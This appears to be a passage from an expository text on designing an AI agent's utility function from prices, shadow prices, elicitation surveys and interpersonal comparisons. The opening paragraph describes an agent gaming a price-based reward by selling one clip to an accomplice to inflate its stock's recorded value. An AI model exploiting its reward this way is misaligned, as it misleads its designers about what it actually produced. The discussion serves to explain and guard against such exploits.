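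An agent can exploit a price-based reward without a central bank. Suppose its designers value its stock of 1,000 clips at the most recent sale price. The agent can sell one clip to an accomplice for $10 and raise the stock's recorded value from $10 to almost $10,000 without making anything useful.

Designers can make this harder by using prices recorded before the agent acts, from markets too large for it to influence. These prices go out of date, however, so the agent will keep using wire as if it were cheap during a shortage. Designers also have to protect the reward calculation as well as the data, because accurate prices would not help if the calculation reversed their sign. Henry and colleagues cite an experiment by Urbina and colleagues (2022) in which inverting the reward model of a drug-discovery system made it design lethal toxins, and they warn that inverting their own model could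 be catastrophic.

### Whether money's value is circular

Some economists have objected that using the marginal utility of money to explain prices is circular. A dollar is worth what it will buy, which depends on prices, but prices depend on how much people value a dollar. *On the marginal utility of fiat money* (Reiss, 2021) illustrates the objection with a barter economy whose government issues shillings and tells everyone to trade with them. Sellers can't decide how many shillings to ask until they know what a shilling buys, and nobody knows that until sellers have set their prices. Reiss quotes Paul Mattick, who wrote that economists abandoned the whole theory of marginal utility because of this circularity.

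Reiss replies that two quantities can depend on each other and still settle at definite values. If prices are too high, people's savings buy less than they would like, so they spend less to rebuild them. Unsold goods pile up, and sellers cut prices. If prices are too low, savings buy more than people need, so they spend more, stocks run down and sellers raise prices.

He tested the idea in a simulation of 30 agents who all make and sell a single product. Each agent compares the prices of three others chosen at random and buys from the cheapest if the utility of the extra goods outweighs the utility of the money it would give up. It values its savings by how many days of consumption they would buy at current prices. A seller whose storeroom will be full within three days cuts its price by 15%, and one whose storeroom will be empty within three days raises it by 10%. The average price settled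 at the same level whatever the starting price.

The result shows that the circularity can be overcome, but the model is much simpler than a real economy. It has no banks, loans or taxes, and Reiss gives every agent the same starting price, so it doesn't address the first day of the shilling puzzle. The size of a shilling is also arbitrary under his rules, because doubling everyone's savings and every price would change nobody's decisions, just as doubling every utility doesn't change an agent's choices.

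The circularity objection matters little in practice for an office agent, because prices already exist. As Reiss points out, people who know the prices can value money by the goods they would buy with it, and the agent's designers can do the same. Circularity becomes a practical problem if many agents set their values from prices that their own purchases largely determine, because those prices would partly reflect the agents' earlier values.

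### A price for small risks of death

Safety, clean air and good health have no direct market price. An analyst can value such goods with a shadow price, a money value that replaces a missing or misleading market price. Without one, an agent that adds up dollars will treat the good as worthless. HM Treasury says that leaving risks to life out of an appraisal amounts to giving human safety a value of zero.

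The value of a statistical life is the best-known shadow price. It comes from what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life.

That total is the current US figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012 after a review of the evidence on willingness to pay. The department has since raised it by 56% to account for inflation and growth in real incomes, without making a new estimate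 of how people trade money against risk.

The value of a statistical life applies to small changes in risk spread over many people. It does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and HM Treasury warns that the UK's equivalent values are not for emergencies or rescues. An agent that ignored this limit would be applying a value for small changes to large ones, as it would if it valued its millionth clip like its first. At 25 cents a clip, preventing one death would have the same value as 57 million clips only if every clip were as useful as the first one in an empty drawer.

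### A price for a year of wellbeing

A change can also make a life better or worse without affecting its length. The UK's shadow price for such changes is set per wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, published in 2025, still gives this as the standard value.

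The two ends of the range come from separate calculations. The lower one starts from the official value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8. HM Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is no better than death, so a year in full health corresponds to 8 − 1 = 7 points, and one point is worth £70,158/7 = £10,023. This assumption is a judgement. A small UK study by Peasgood and colleagues (2018) found that people were indifferent between living and death at about 2, but HM Treasury thought this too high because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than take their own lives. Using 2 would raise the result to about £11,700, though this recalculation is not in the guidance.

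The upper figure uses the effect of income on life satisfaction. Fujiwara (2021) estimated that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, with a coefficient that HM Treasury converted to 1.96 on the 0-to-10 scale. If *S* is life satisfaction and *M* is income, then

d*S*/d*M* = 1.96/*M*.

An extra pound therefore adds 1.96/*M* points, so one point is worth *M*/1.96 pounds, or £15,649 at average earnings of £30,673. HM Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint.

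Taking the midpoint created an inconsistency. At £13,000 a point, the seven points in a year of full health are worth £91,000, about 30% more than the £70,158 used to derive the lower figure. (HM Treasury does not make this comparison.) An agent with both official values in its database would value the same healthy year differently depending on which one it used.

The income effect is also far less certain than the range suggests. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which is not government policy, describes coefficients between 0.35 and 0.50 as the most robust estimates of the long-run effect of income. But a coefficient of 0.35 would make one point worth around £80,000, more than the official value of a year of life. The paper calls such values implausibly high given the existing official ones. It recommends the £13,000 mainly for consistency with those, and acknowledges that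 it may be conservative. Huang and colleagues (2018) provide some independent support for the lower end. They found that a one-off income loss of about £9,000 (£10,246 in 2019 prices) lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year.

The standard value rises in a straight line, so it puts the same amount on losing a point as on gaining one. HM Treasury allows a sensitivity test with a curve for changes above about half a point. With the same earnings and coefficient, the curve implies that a person would pay at most about £12,300 to gain a point and would need about £20,400 in compensation for losing one. (These two results apply HM Treasury's formula and do not appear in its guidance.) The amounts differ because each pound matters more to someone who has just given up income than to someone who has just received it.

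The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of unit. HM Treasury compares two sets of values for floods that hit customers of Anglian Water, an English water company. Sewage flooding inside a home comes to £145,220 per property using WELLBYs, but £101,500 using surveys of what people would pay to reduce the risk. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures are £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury suggests that part of the gap may arise because the WELLBY values are based on floods people experienced, while the survey values are based on hypothetical risks.

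Anyone using the £13,000 today also has to update it. HM Treasury multiplies it by the ratio of current prices to base-year prices, and by the same ratio for real income per head raised to the power 1.3. The income adjustment keeps the utility of a point constant, since an extra pound is worth less to richer people. For example, if prices had risen by 25% and real income per head by 2%, the value would be about £16,700.

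The WELLBY is not a sound basis for pricing the paperclip as well, because nothing in the mood model ties a hedon to a point of life satisfaction. Dividing £13,000 by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives about 2.5 pence for one point of life satisfaction lasting one minute. If a hedon were the same size as a point, the first clip's 15 hedon-minutes would be worth about 37 pence. That is not far from the 25 cents for the time it saves, but the agreement is a coincidence. HM Treasury recommends no standard method for pricing momentary feelings, and it has less confidence in life-satisfaction estimates for events as minor as an extra trip to the cinema.

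## Finding out what a unit is worth to a person

When a good has no suitable market price or official value, an agent's designers can ask people what it is worth to them, or give them choices and work backwards. Simply asking has an obvious weakness. A worker who expects to pay whatever she names will name too little, and one who expects her employer to pay may name too much. Researchers use four main methods to get better answers. (As before, the figures for the office and its town are illustrative.)

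### A bid that cannot change the price

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which dates from the 1960s, a worker names the most she would pay for a box of clips, and a random device then draws a price. She buys the box at the drawn price if that price is no higher than her bid, and otherwise buys nothing. Her bid therefore affects whether she buys, but not how much she pays if she does.

Suppose the box is worth 60 cents to her and every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely. Bidding 80 instead of 60 changes the outcome only if the price falls between 60 and 80, and then she pays more than the box is worth to her. If she bids 40, she misses the bargains between 40 and 60. On average she gains 18 cents by bidding 60 and only 16 by bidding 40 or 80. Her best bid is therefore her true value, and the same reasoning applies to any range of prices.

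Although people have a reason to be honest, they have little reason to be precise, because the penalty for a small error is tiny. With these prices, a bid of *b* by someone whose true value is *v* loses (*b* − *v*)²/200 cents on average, so a 10-cent error costs half a cent.

The procedure also works for sellers, who name the lowest price they would accept and then sell if the drawn price is higher. The range of possible prices can affect their answers, though in theory it shouldn't. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) cites an experiment by Bohm and colleagues (1997) in which sellers asked for more when the top of the range was unrealistically high.

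### Measuring value by risk

The standard gamble is the method that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale. For the office, let no clips have a utility of 0 and five clips a utility of 1. A worker can have two clips for certain, or a gamble with probability *p* of five clips and otherwise none. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.64, then

*U*(2 clips) = 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0 = 0.64.

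The indifference probability is the utility. If the same questions about one, three and four clips give 0.36, 0.84 and 0.96, the answers fit the curve (10*n* − *n*²)/25. Converting these utilities to dollars requires a dollar value from another source. If five clips are worth 50 cents, two clips, with a utility of 0.64, are worth 32 cents.

A bet can also extend the scale beyond its starting points. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, starts from one utile, or utility unit. To find a prize worth *r* utiles, he imagines a bet that loses one utile with probability *r*/(*r* + 1) and otherwise wins the prize. The prize that makes the bet fair is worth *r* utiles. For a prize worth 4 utiles, the chance of losing is 80%.

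In medicine, the two ends of the scale are often full health and death. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical question. A patient imagines having a condition that limits her activities, and says whether she would take a pill that cures it with probability *p* but otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies *p* until her answer changes. If that happens at 0.9, life with the condition has a utility of 0.9.

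The order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities affects the result. People are also most likely to make mistakes near the point of indifference, which is what the interviewer is trying to find. Chajewska and colleagues add that different elicitation methods produce very different results for the same person.

### Surveys about things nobody sells

A contingent valuation survey describes a change that people can't buy and asks what they would pay for it. Suppose a clip factory could stop its night-time noise, and the town wants to know what a year of quiet nights is worth to residents. People find it hard to name a figure unprompted, so the survey asks each household whether it would pay one given price, and varies that price between households.

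If 80% say yes to $5, 60% to $10, 40% to $20 and 10% to $40, then 10% of households would pay at least $40, another 30% at least $20, another 20% at least $10, and another 20% at least $5. The average is at least

0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = $13.

A quiet year is worth at least $26,000 to 2,000 households. The true figure is probably higher, because some people who agreed to pay $40 might have agreed to pay $60.

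### Working backwards from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, including price. Researchers then use a discrete choice model to estimate the weight of each attribute. They have used such experiments to estimate the monetary value of better chatbot answers, and have also given language models similar choices.

Suppose office managers choose between boxes of clips that differ in price and in whether the clips are rustproof. The model gives each box a score

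*V* = β_r × rustproof + β_p × price,

where "rustproof" is 1 or 0, and adds a random term for everything else that affects a choice. In the most common version, the probability of choosing box A over box B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B))).

If 65% choose the rustproof box when the prices are equal, β_r is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.6. If 57% choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical boxes that differ by $1, β_p is about −0.3. Willingness to pay for rustproofing is the attribute's coefficient divided by minus the price coefficient:

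WTP = β_r / (−β_p) = 0.6/0.3 = $2.

At a $2 premium the two scores are equal, and the model predicts that the managers will split evenly between the boxes.

### Strong preferences or careful answers

The size of each coefficient depends on both how much people value the attribute and how consistently they choose. If *s* is the size of the random term, we can estimate only each attribute's true weight divided by *s* from the choices, because doubling every weight and *s* leaves every choice probability the same.

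Suppose two managers both give rustproofing a true weight of 1.8 and a dollar a true weight of 0.9. One answers carefully, with *s* equal to 1, and chooses the rustproof box 86% of the time when prices are equal. The other answers while on the phone, with *s* equal to 3, and chooses it 65% of the time. The fitted coefficients are 1.8 and −0.9 for the careful manager and 0.6 and −0.3 for the distracted one. An agent that used these coefficients as utilities would conclude that the careful manager values rustproofing three times as much as the distracted one does.

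Dividing by the price coefficient removes the error, because both coefficients contain the same *s*:

(1.8/*s*) / (0.9/*s*) = 1.8/0.9 = $2.

The marginal utility of money, λ, is the negative of the price coefficient, and it is measured in units of that person's noise. Dividing by λ cancels this unit, as it did for the agent buying clips and paper.

The noise cancels out of the ratio only if it affects price and rustproofing equally, and a manager who finds the technical description confusing may choose more erratically when rustproofing is involved. The ratio is also unstable when price has little effect on people's choices. If the price coefficient could be anywhere from −0.2 to −0.4, willingness to pay could range from $3 to $1.50.

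Averaging coefficients over people can also mislead. Suppose every manager has a coefficient of 0.6 for rustproofing, but half have a price coefficient of −0.1 and half −0.5. The two groups would pay $6 and $1.20, an average of $3.60, but dividing the average coefficients (0.6 and −0.3) gives $2.

### Buying, selling and imaginary money

In standard theory, the most someone would pay for a small good is almost the same as the least they would accept to give it up. HM Treasury's income curve puts them far apart for a whole point of life satisfaction, but on the same curve the two prices of a £5 mug would differ by less than a tenth of a penny. (HM Treasury does not make this calculation.)

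In experiments, the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer is much larger. The usual design gives some participants a product and asks what they would sell it for, then asks other participants what they would pay for it. Uncertainty about the product can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears with lotteries whose prizes and odds are fully known. With these lotteries, selling prices exceed buying prices by more than half a standard deviation on average.

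Loss aversion is the usual explanation for why people demand more to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Suppose each worker would pay 25 cents for a clip but want 50 cents to give one up. An agent that values gains at the buying price and losses at the selling price will move a clip from one worker to another only if the second needs it more than twice as much. An agent that uses the buying price for everything will move clips freely and annoy the people who lose them. If the designers decide that attachment to a clip counts, they can use buying prices for new clips and selling prices for clips the agent takes away.

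People may also answer differently when they don't have to pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a meta-analysis, defines hypothetical bias as the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. It also reports that indirect methods are commonly assumed in marketing to be more accurate than direct questions. But a choice experiment, which is an indirect method, has no obvious protection against this bias when the money is imaginary. If the managers in the rustproofing experiment gave price less weight because they weren't spending anything, the price coefficient might shrink from −0.3 to −0.2. Their apparent willingness to pay would then rise from $2 to $3.

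If every stated value were too high by the same percentage, the agent's exchange rates between goods would still be correct. They become wrong when designers mix sources. An agent that takes the value of quiet nights from a survey and the value of clips from shop prices would overvalue quiet nights relative to clips by the full amount of the survey's bias.

### Numbers that pull on the answer

Real purchases don't guarantee stable values either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure set the price in the second case.

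The number had no bearing on the products, but it strongly affected the bids. The table shows the average bids for two computer accessories, with the students divided into fifths by their numbers. (The last column is calculated from the others and does not appear in the paper.)

| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Keyboard ÷ trackball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 |
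| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 |

Both bids more than tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest, while the keyboard bid stayed at roughly twice the trackball bid. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. It suggests that designers may be able to learn the exchange rate between two similar goods even from people whose dollar valuations are unreliable.

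Later experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for people to remember. Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second scream to 132 people, most of them students. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing sounds of various lengths. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and the gap persisted through nine rounds. People who had seen no starting price asked for 44 cents on average. All three groups demanded more for longer sounds, in similar proportions.

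The order of the questions also affected the prices. In an experiment with longer sounds, students who started with the shortest asked $3.78 for 100 seconds and $7.15 for 600. Students who started with the longest asked $2.01 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. But when the students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, neither the order nor the starting number affected where it ranked.

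Trading didn't correct the error caused by the starting price. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which students competed to be paid for listening to sounds. Students were paid an average of 8 cents per sound when the starting price had been 10 cents, and 59 cents when it had been a dollar. Bids became more alike within each auction group, but the low and high groups did not move towards each other. Agreement among traders is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right value.

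In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Srivastava, Vul and Schrater doubt that people have any fixed value for a utility function to represent. They base this on an experiment in which people paid to avoid electric shocks. The price of avoiding the same shock varied with how much money the experimenters had given them and with the other shock in the comparison. If Srivastava and colleagues are right, a calibration can match people's choices in a particular setting, but no single value holds across all settings.

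Other researchers have found much weaker anchoring. Ioannidis and colleagues had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price below €10, decide whether to sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then name the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls asked for €5.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

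Some of the disagreement may come from what participants believe about the starting number. Ioannidis and colleagues compared 19 studies and found a sizeable effect when the number was informative or could have seemed so, but none when it was clearly random. They note that about a third of the participants in an earlier experiment thought their social security number was informative. Only a few of the 19 studies used clearly random numbers, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, also reports a large overall effect that shrinks or disappears with random numbers.

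The evidence on real money is less consistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links financial incentives to weaker anchoring, but Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, found no discernible difference with incentives in a meta-analysis of 53 studies. His overall estimate of the anchoring effect was moderate and smaller than the early results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, dispute one reported failure to replicate the work of Ariely and colleagues, arguing that its results were entirely consistent with the original.

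Numbers that look informative, such as a suggested price or the first figure in a survey, pose the greatest risk of biasing people's valuations. Designers can test for this bias by giving different people different starting figures. If people who see higher figures give higher answers, the dollar values are unreliable, although the ratios between similar goods may still be usable.

### Why small gambles give a bad curve

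Designers who use gambles to fit a utility curve for money face another problem. Under expected utility theory, a person refuses a favourable bet only because money has diminishing marginal utility, so the dollars she could lose matter more to her than the dollars she could win. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that this explanation has absurd consequences for small bets. If someone would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, the theory implies that she would also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum.

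The proof needs only a utility curve that rises and never gets steeper. (The steps below follow Rabin's reasoning, but the totals do not appear in his paper.) Let *r* be the utility she would lose with $100. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 is worth at most *r*. She would also refuse it if she were $110 richer, so the second $110 is worth no more than the last $100 of the first $110, which is at most 10/11 of *r*. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. The value of any prize is therefore at most

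*r* (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11*r*.

Losses grow in the other direction. The second $100 she loses costs at least *r*. Because she would refuse the bet at lower levels of wealth too, each later $100 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $100 two steps before it. Losing $1,000 costs at least

2*r* (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2*r*.

Since 12.2*r* is more than 11*r*, no prize is large enough.

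In *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, Collins describes a test in which 71% of a bank's private wealth clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a bet like the small one. They would almost certainly accept an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $1,000.

An agent fitted to such refusals would behave strangely. Suppose its designers find a manager who is indifferent to the $100/$110 bet and fit the standard exponential curve, in which the utility of wealth *w* is 1 − e^(−*aw*). This gives an *a* of about 0.0009. The agent would then refuse a 50/50 bet that risked a $770 loss, however large the possible gain.

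The curve fitted to a few cautious answers about a $100 bet would also ruin the exchange rate between clips and money, because λ falls as the budget grows. If the budget grew by $10,000, the agent would value a dollar at less than an eight-thousandth of its former value. If the utility of clips stayed the same, the agent would pay about $1,200 for a clip that had been worth 25 cents.

Rabin shows that refusing the small bet over a limited range of wealth is enough to imply implausible refusals of larger bets, which answers the possible objection that nobody refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse an even bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. This holds even if her marginal utility stops falling above $350,000.

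Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, which applies to changes in wealth, not its level. If losses count double, a person won't risk $100 to gain $110 at even odds, but will risk $1,000 to gain anything over $2,000. People also tend to judge each bet in isolation. Many would turn down a single even bet to lose $100 or gain $200, yet most would accept 100 of them together, since the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is 1 in 2,300.

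Some economists reply that the theorem refutes only the version of expected utility theory in which outcomes are levels of total wealth. If outcomes are changes in income, refusing the small bet has no such consequences. Their opponents answer that prospect theory already measures outcomes as changes from a starting point, and that doing so gives up much of what made expected utility attractive. The designers of an agent can't settle this by relabeling its outcomes as changes, because an agent that values changes in its budget may choose differently between the same final budgets depending on where it started.

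For small sums, the safest utility curve to assume is nearly a straight line. A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, a common choice for income, would accept a coin flip that risks $100 to win anything over $100.10. Designers who want the curve for large sums have to estimate it from large decisions, because choices in small gambles mainly reflect how people feel about losing.

The theorem also undermines a common precaution in experiments. To avoid assuming that $10 is worth twice as much as $5, researchers sometimes pay people with a 10% or 5% chance of winning $100, because under expected utility theory the 10% chance is worth exactly twice the 5% chance. Rabin notes that the theory makes this precaution unnecessary, since it implies that people value sums as small as $5 and $10 almost in proportion to their size. If participants are noticeably cautious about such sums, the theory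 does not describe them and the precaution may not work.

### Choosing the next question

Even with a good method, learning a person's whole utility function takes time because the person must answer many questions. An agent can ask fewer by choosing only questions whose answers could change its decision.

Suppose the office agent can either make a batch of clips or refill the printer, which is worth 50 cents. It thinks the batch is equally likely to be worth 20 cents or 100. If it doesn't ask anyone, it makes the clips, because their expected value is 60 cents. If it first asks a worker whether the batch is worth more than 50 cents, it can make the clips when she says yes and refill the printer when she says no. The expected value is then (100 + 50)/2, or 75 cents, so her answer is worth 15 cents. Asking whether the batch is worth more than 10 cents would be pointless, because she would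 say yes in either case.

If the question takes 30 seconds of her time, it costs 25 cents at the rate used earlier, and the agent shouldn't ask. But if the same decision comes up every day and her answer stays valid, asking pays for itself on the second day.

Chajewska and colleagues used this principle to build a program for pregnant women considering prenatal tests. The more accurate of the two tests carried a higher risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors had been recommending testing to every woman over 35, whatever her preferences. The decision model had 108 outcomes, far too many to assess each one with a standard gamble.

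The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from women interviewed earlier. It finds the best plan for the average utilities and estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, if it recommended that plan immediately. If the expected loss is above a threshold, it calculates the value of possible standard-gamble questions and presents the most valuable one. Her answer rules out some utility functions, and the program repeats these steps until the expected loss no longer exceeds the threshold.

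The program can ask about a miscarriage and then about a different outcome, using a single probability each time, whereas the traditional interview stays on one outcome until it finds the exact point of indifference. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best probabilities to ask about are those at which two plans are equally good, so the program needs to check only a limited number of possible questions.

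The program was tested on 51 utility functions from an earlier study, with the distribution estimated from four fifths of the women and the tests run on the rest. With the looser stopping threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The questions were also easier than usual because most were far from the point of indifference.

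Some recommendations were poor despite the averages. The largest loss was 0.087 with the stricter threshold and 0.28 with the looser one, which is more than a quarter of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. The test also used utilities already on file, so it could not show how the program would handle confused or inconsistent answers from women.

The program looks only one question ahead, which *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* calls myopic, so it can undervalue a question that is useless alone but decisive when combined with a second. Chajewska and colleagues recognised this problem but considered a full calculation intractable.

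The program also depends on data from similar people. Wang and Boutilier avoid the need for such data by choosing standard-gamble questions that reduce the worst possible regret, which is the most the user could lose by following the recommendation instead of the best alternative. Suppose the office agent knows only that the batch is worth between 20 and 100 cents. Making clips could lose the user 30 cents compared with the printer job, and refilling the printer could lose the user 50 cents compared with making clips. The agent would make clips if it had to choose now, but asking whether the batch is worth more than 50 cents, the switching point, would remove all the regret. This approach needs no probabilities, but it can use up questions on very unlikely extreme cases.

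By 2026, language models could conduct such interviews in ordinary conversation. If a worker says she is always hunting for clips on Mondays, the model could assign a higher value to Monday's batch and ask about the other days. An answer still has value only if it could change the decision. If the model also supplies the starting guess about what people like her want, a wrong guess can lead it to skip the questions that would reveal the error.

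A fluent interviewer could also make anchoring worse. If a system that seems to know about office supplies asks a worker, "Would you pay 50 cents for these?", she has reason to treat the figure as information. The interviewer can ask for her own figure before it mentions any price, or begin with choices between goods, where there is stronger evidence that people's values are stable.

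## Comparing value between people

An agent can serve one worker by learning her utility function, but to serve several people it also has to add up their values. The agent can't tell from their choices how large one person's utility unit is compared with another's. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves her choices the same but gives her ten times as much influence on the total.

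Suppose an agent has time for one of three jobs, and two people have a stake in the choice. Ann is rich and Ben is poor. The table shows the most each would pay for each job. (All figures for Ann and Ben in this section are illustrative and come from no source.)

| Job | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | **$100** |
| B | $40 | $8 | $48 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $10 |

If the agent adds up dollars, it picks A, but this assumes a dollar brings Ann and Ben the same utility. If a dollar brings Ben *w* times as much as it brings Ann, the totals are 100 for A, 40 + 8*w* for B and 10*w* for C. A is best if *w* is below 7.5, B is best if *w* is between 7.5 and 20, and C is best if *w* is above 20. The agent needs a value for *w*, but it can't infer one from what Ann and Ben buy.

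Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of utility levels, such as whether Ann is happier than Ben overall, from comparisons of utility differences. An agent that maximises the sum of people's utilities needs only the differences, since the zero of each person's scale doesn't affect its choice. An agent that always helps the worst-off person needs the levels to identify that person.

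### Robbins's objection

Robbins (1932) argued in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that the law of diminishing marginal utility compares only one person's successive pounds, not a rich person's pound with a poor person's. Many economists had taken the law to imply that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total utility.

Robbins argued that if we disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another at given prices, we can ask him or watch what he buys. But if one person has £1,000 a year, another has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction at the margin, no test can decide between them. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. He wrote that we couldn't show this claim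 was false, though we could call it hateful.

He thought governments could still treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and could defend that assumption as convenient or as an ethical principle, but not as a finding of economics. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a later comment reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with his critics very slender. His argument means that *w* contains a value judgement, which an agent's designers can't remove by collecting more data on purchases.

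### Standing in someone else's position

Harsanyi thought the difficulty of comparing value between people was exaggerated. Someone with a spare concert ticket can usually judge sensibly which friend would enjoy it most. They do this by imagining being in each friend's position, with that friend's tastes instead of their own.

Harsanyi wrote this as an equation. Let *A*ᵢ be the resources available to person *i*, and let *R*ᵢ list the psychological characteristics that explain *i*'s tastes, including the effects of genes, education and experience. Then

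*U*ᵢ(*A*) = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ).

The function *V* stands for the psychological laws that turn circumstances and character into utility, so it is the same for everyone. Ann and Ben differ only in their circumstances and character. We know little about *V* and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but Harsanyi argued that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He conceded that some cases may be impossible to settle, such as whether admirers of very obscure abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

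Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, found a gap in this argument. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If *c* is comfort, *e* is excitement and *t* is age, two functions describe the person's preferences equally well:

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*.

At any given age, Broome's second function *V* (not Harsanyi's *V*) is *U* multiplied by a constant, so *U* and *V* predict the same choices. But with 20 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, *U* rises from 2.4 at age 20 to 2.6 at age 50, while *V* falls from 12.2 to 5.3 (calculated here from Broome's formulas). Neither function shows whether the person is better off at 50, because age is a cause of the person's preferences, not one of the things the person ranks.

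A complete psychological theory might predict all of Ben's choices from his upbringing and circumstances, but it would predict them just as well with his utilities multiplied by ten.

Harsanyi's approach could still work if everyone agreed on which combinations of life and character they would rather have, but Broome doubts that they do. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite, so an agent that consulted both would get conflicting answers.

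Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, accept that people can have preferences about being someone else, so that John might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But they argue that any theory built on such preferences has at least one of three defects: it overrides what people prefer for their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons between people undecided, or makes the link between preferences and wellbeing implausibly holistic.

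Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is to the scale itself. According to *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017), they argued that Harsanyi never connected utilities derived from gambles to wellbeing. Ben's curve might bend more sharply than Ann's only because he dislikes gambling.

These critics can all accept that comparisons between people are possible. They object to deriving them from preferences alone. Greaves and Lederman, for example, take it as a fact that a donor loses far less wellbeing by giving up $5 than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from the mosquito net it buys. A theory that equates wellbeing with pleasure could compare people by the similarity of their brain states. If Henry and colleagues' hedon were a real quantity, it could therefore supply *w*, but nobody has measured it. *Welfare Economics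 and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes a different unit of happiness, the smallest increase that a person can perceive. Using it to compare Ann and Ben still requires assuming that the smallest noticeable increase matters equally in each of them.

### Rules for a common scale

Designers who can't measure *w* can instead normalise people's utility functions, which means rescaling them by a common rule so that they can be added. The zero-one rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Job A then scores 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and C scores 0 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.2 and 1, so the agent does B.

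Other rules equalise a different gap. Mean-max gives everyone the same distance between the average option and the best one, and mean-min does the same for the worst option and the average. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and therefore also its square root, the standard deviation.

| Rule | What it makes equal | Ann's figure | Ben's figure | Implied *w* | Job chosen |
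|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw money | The value of a dollar | $1 | $1 | 1 | A |
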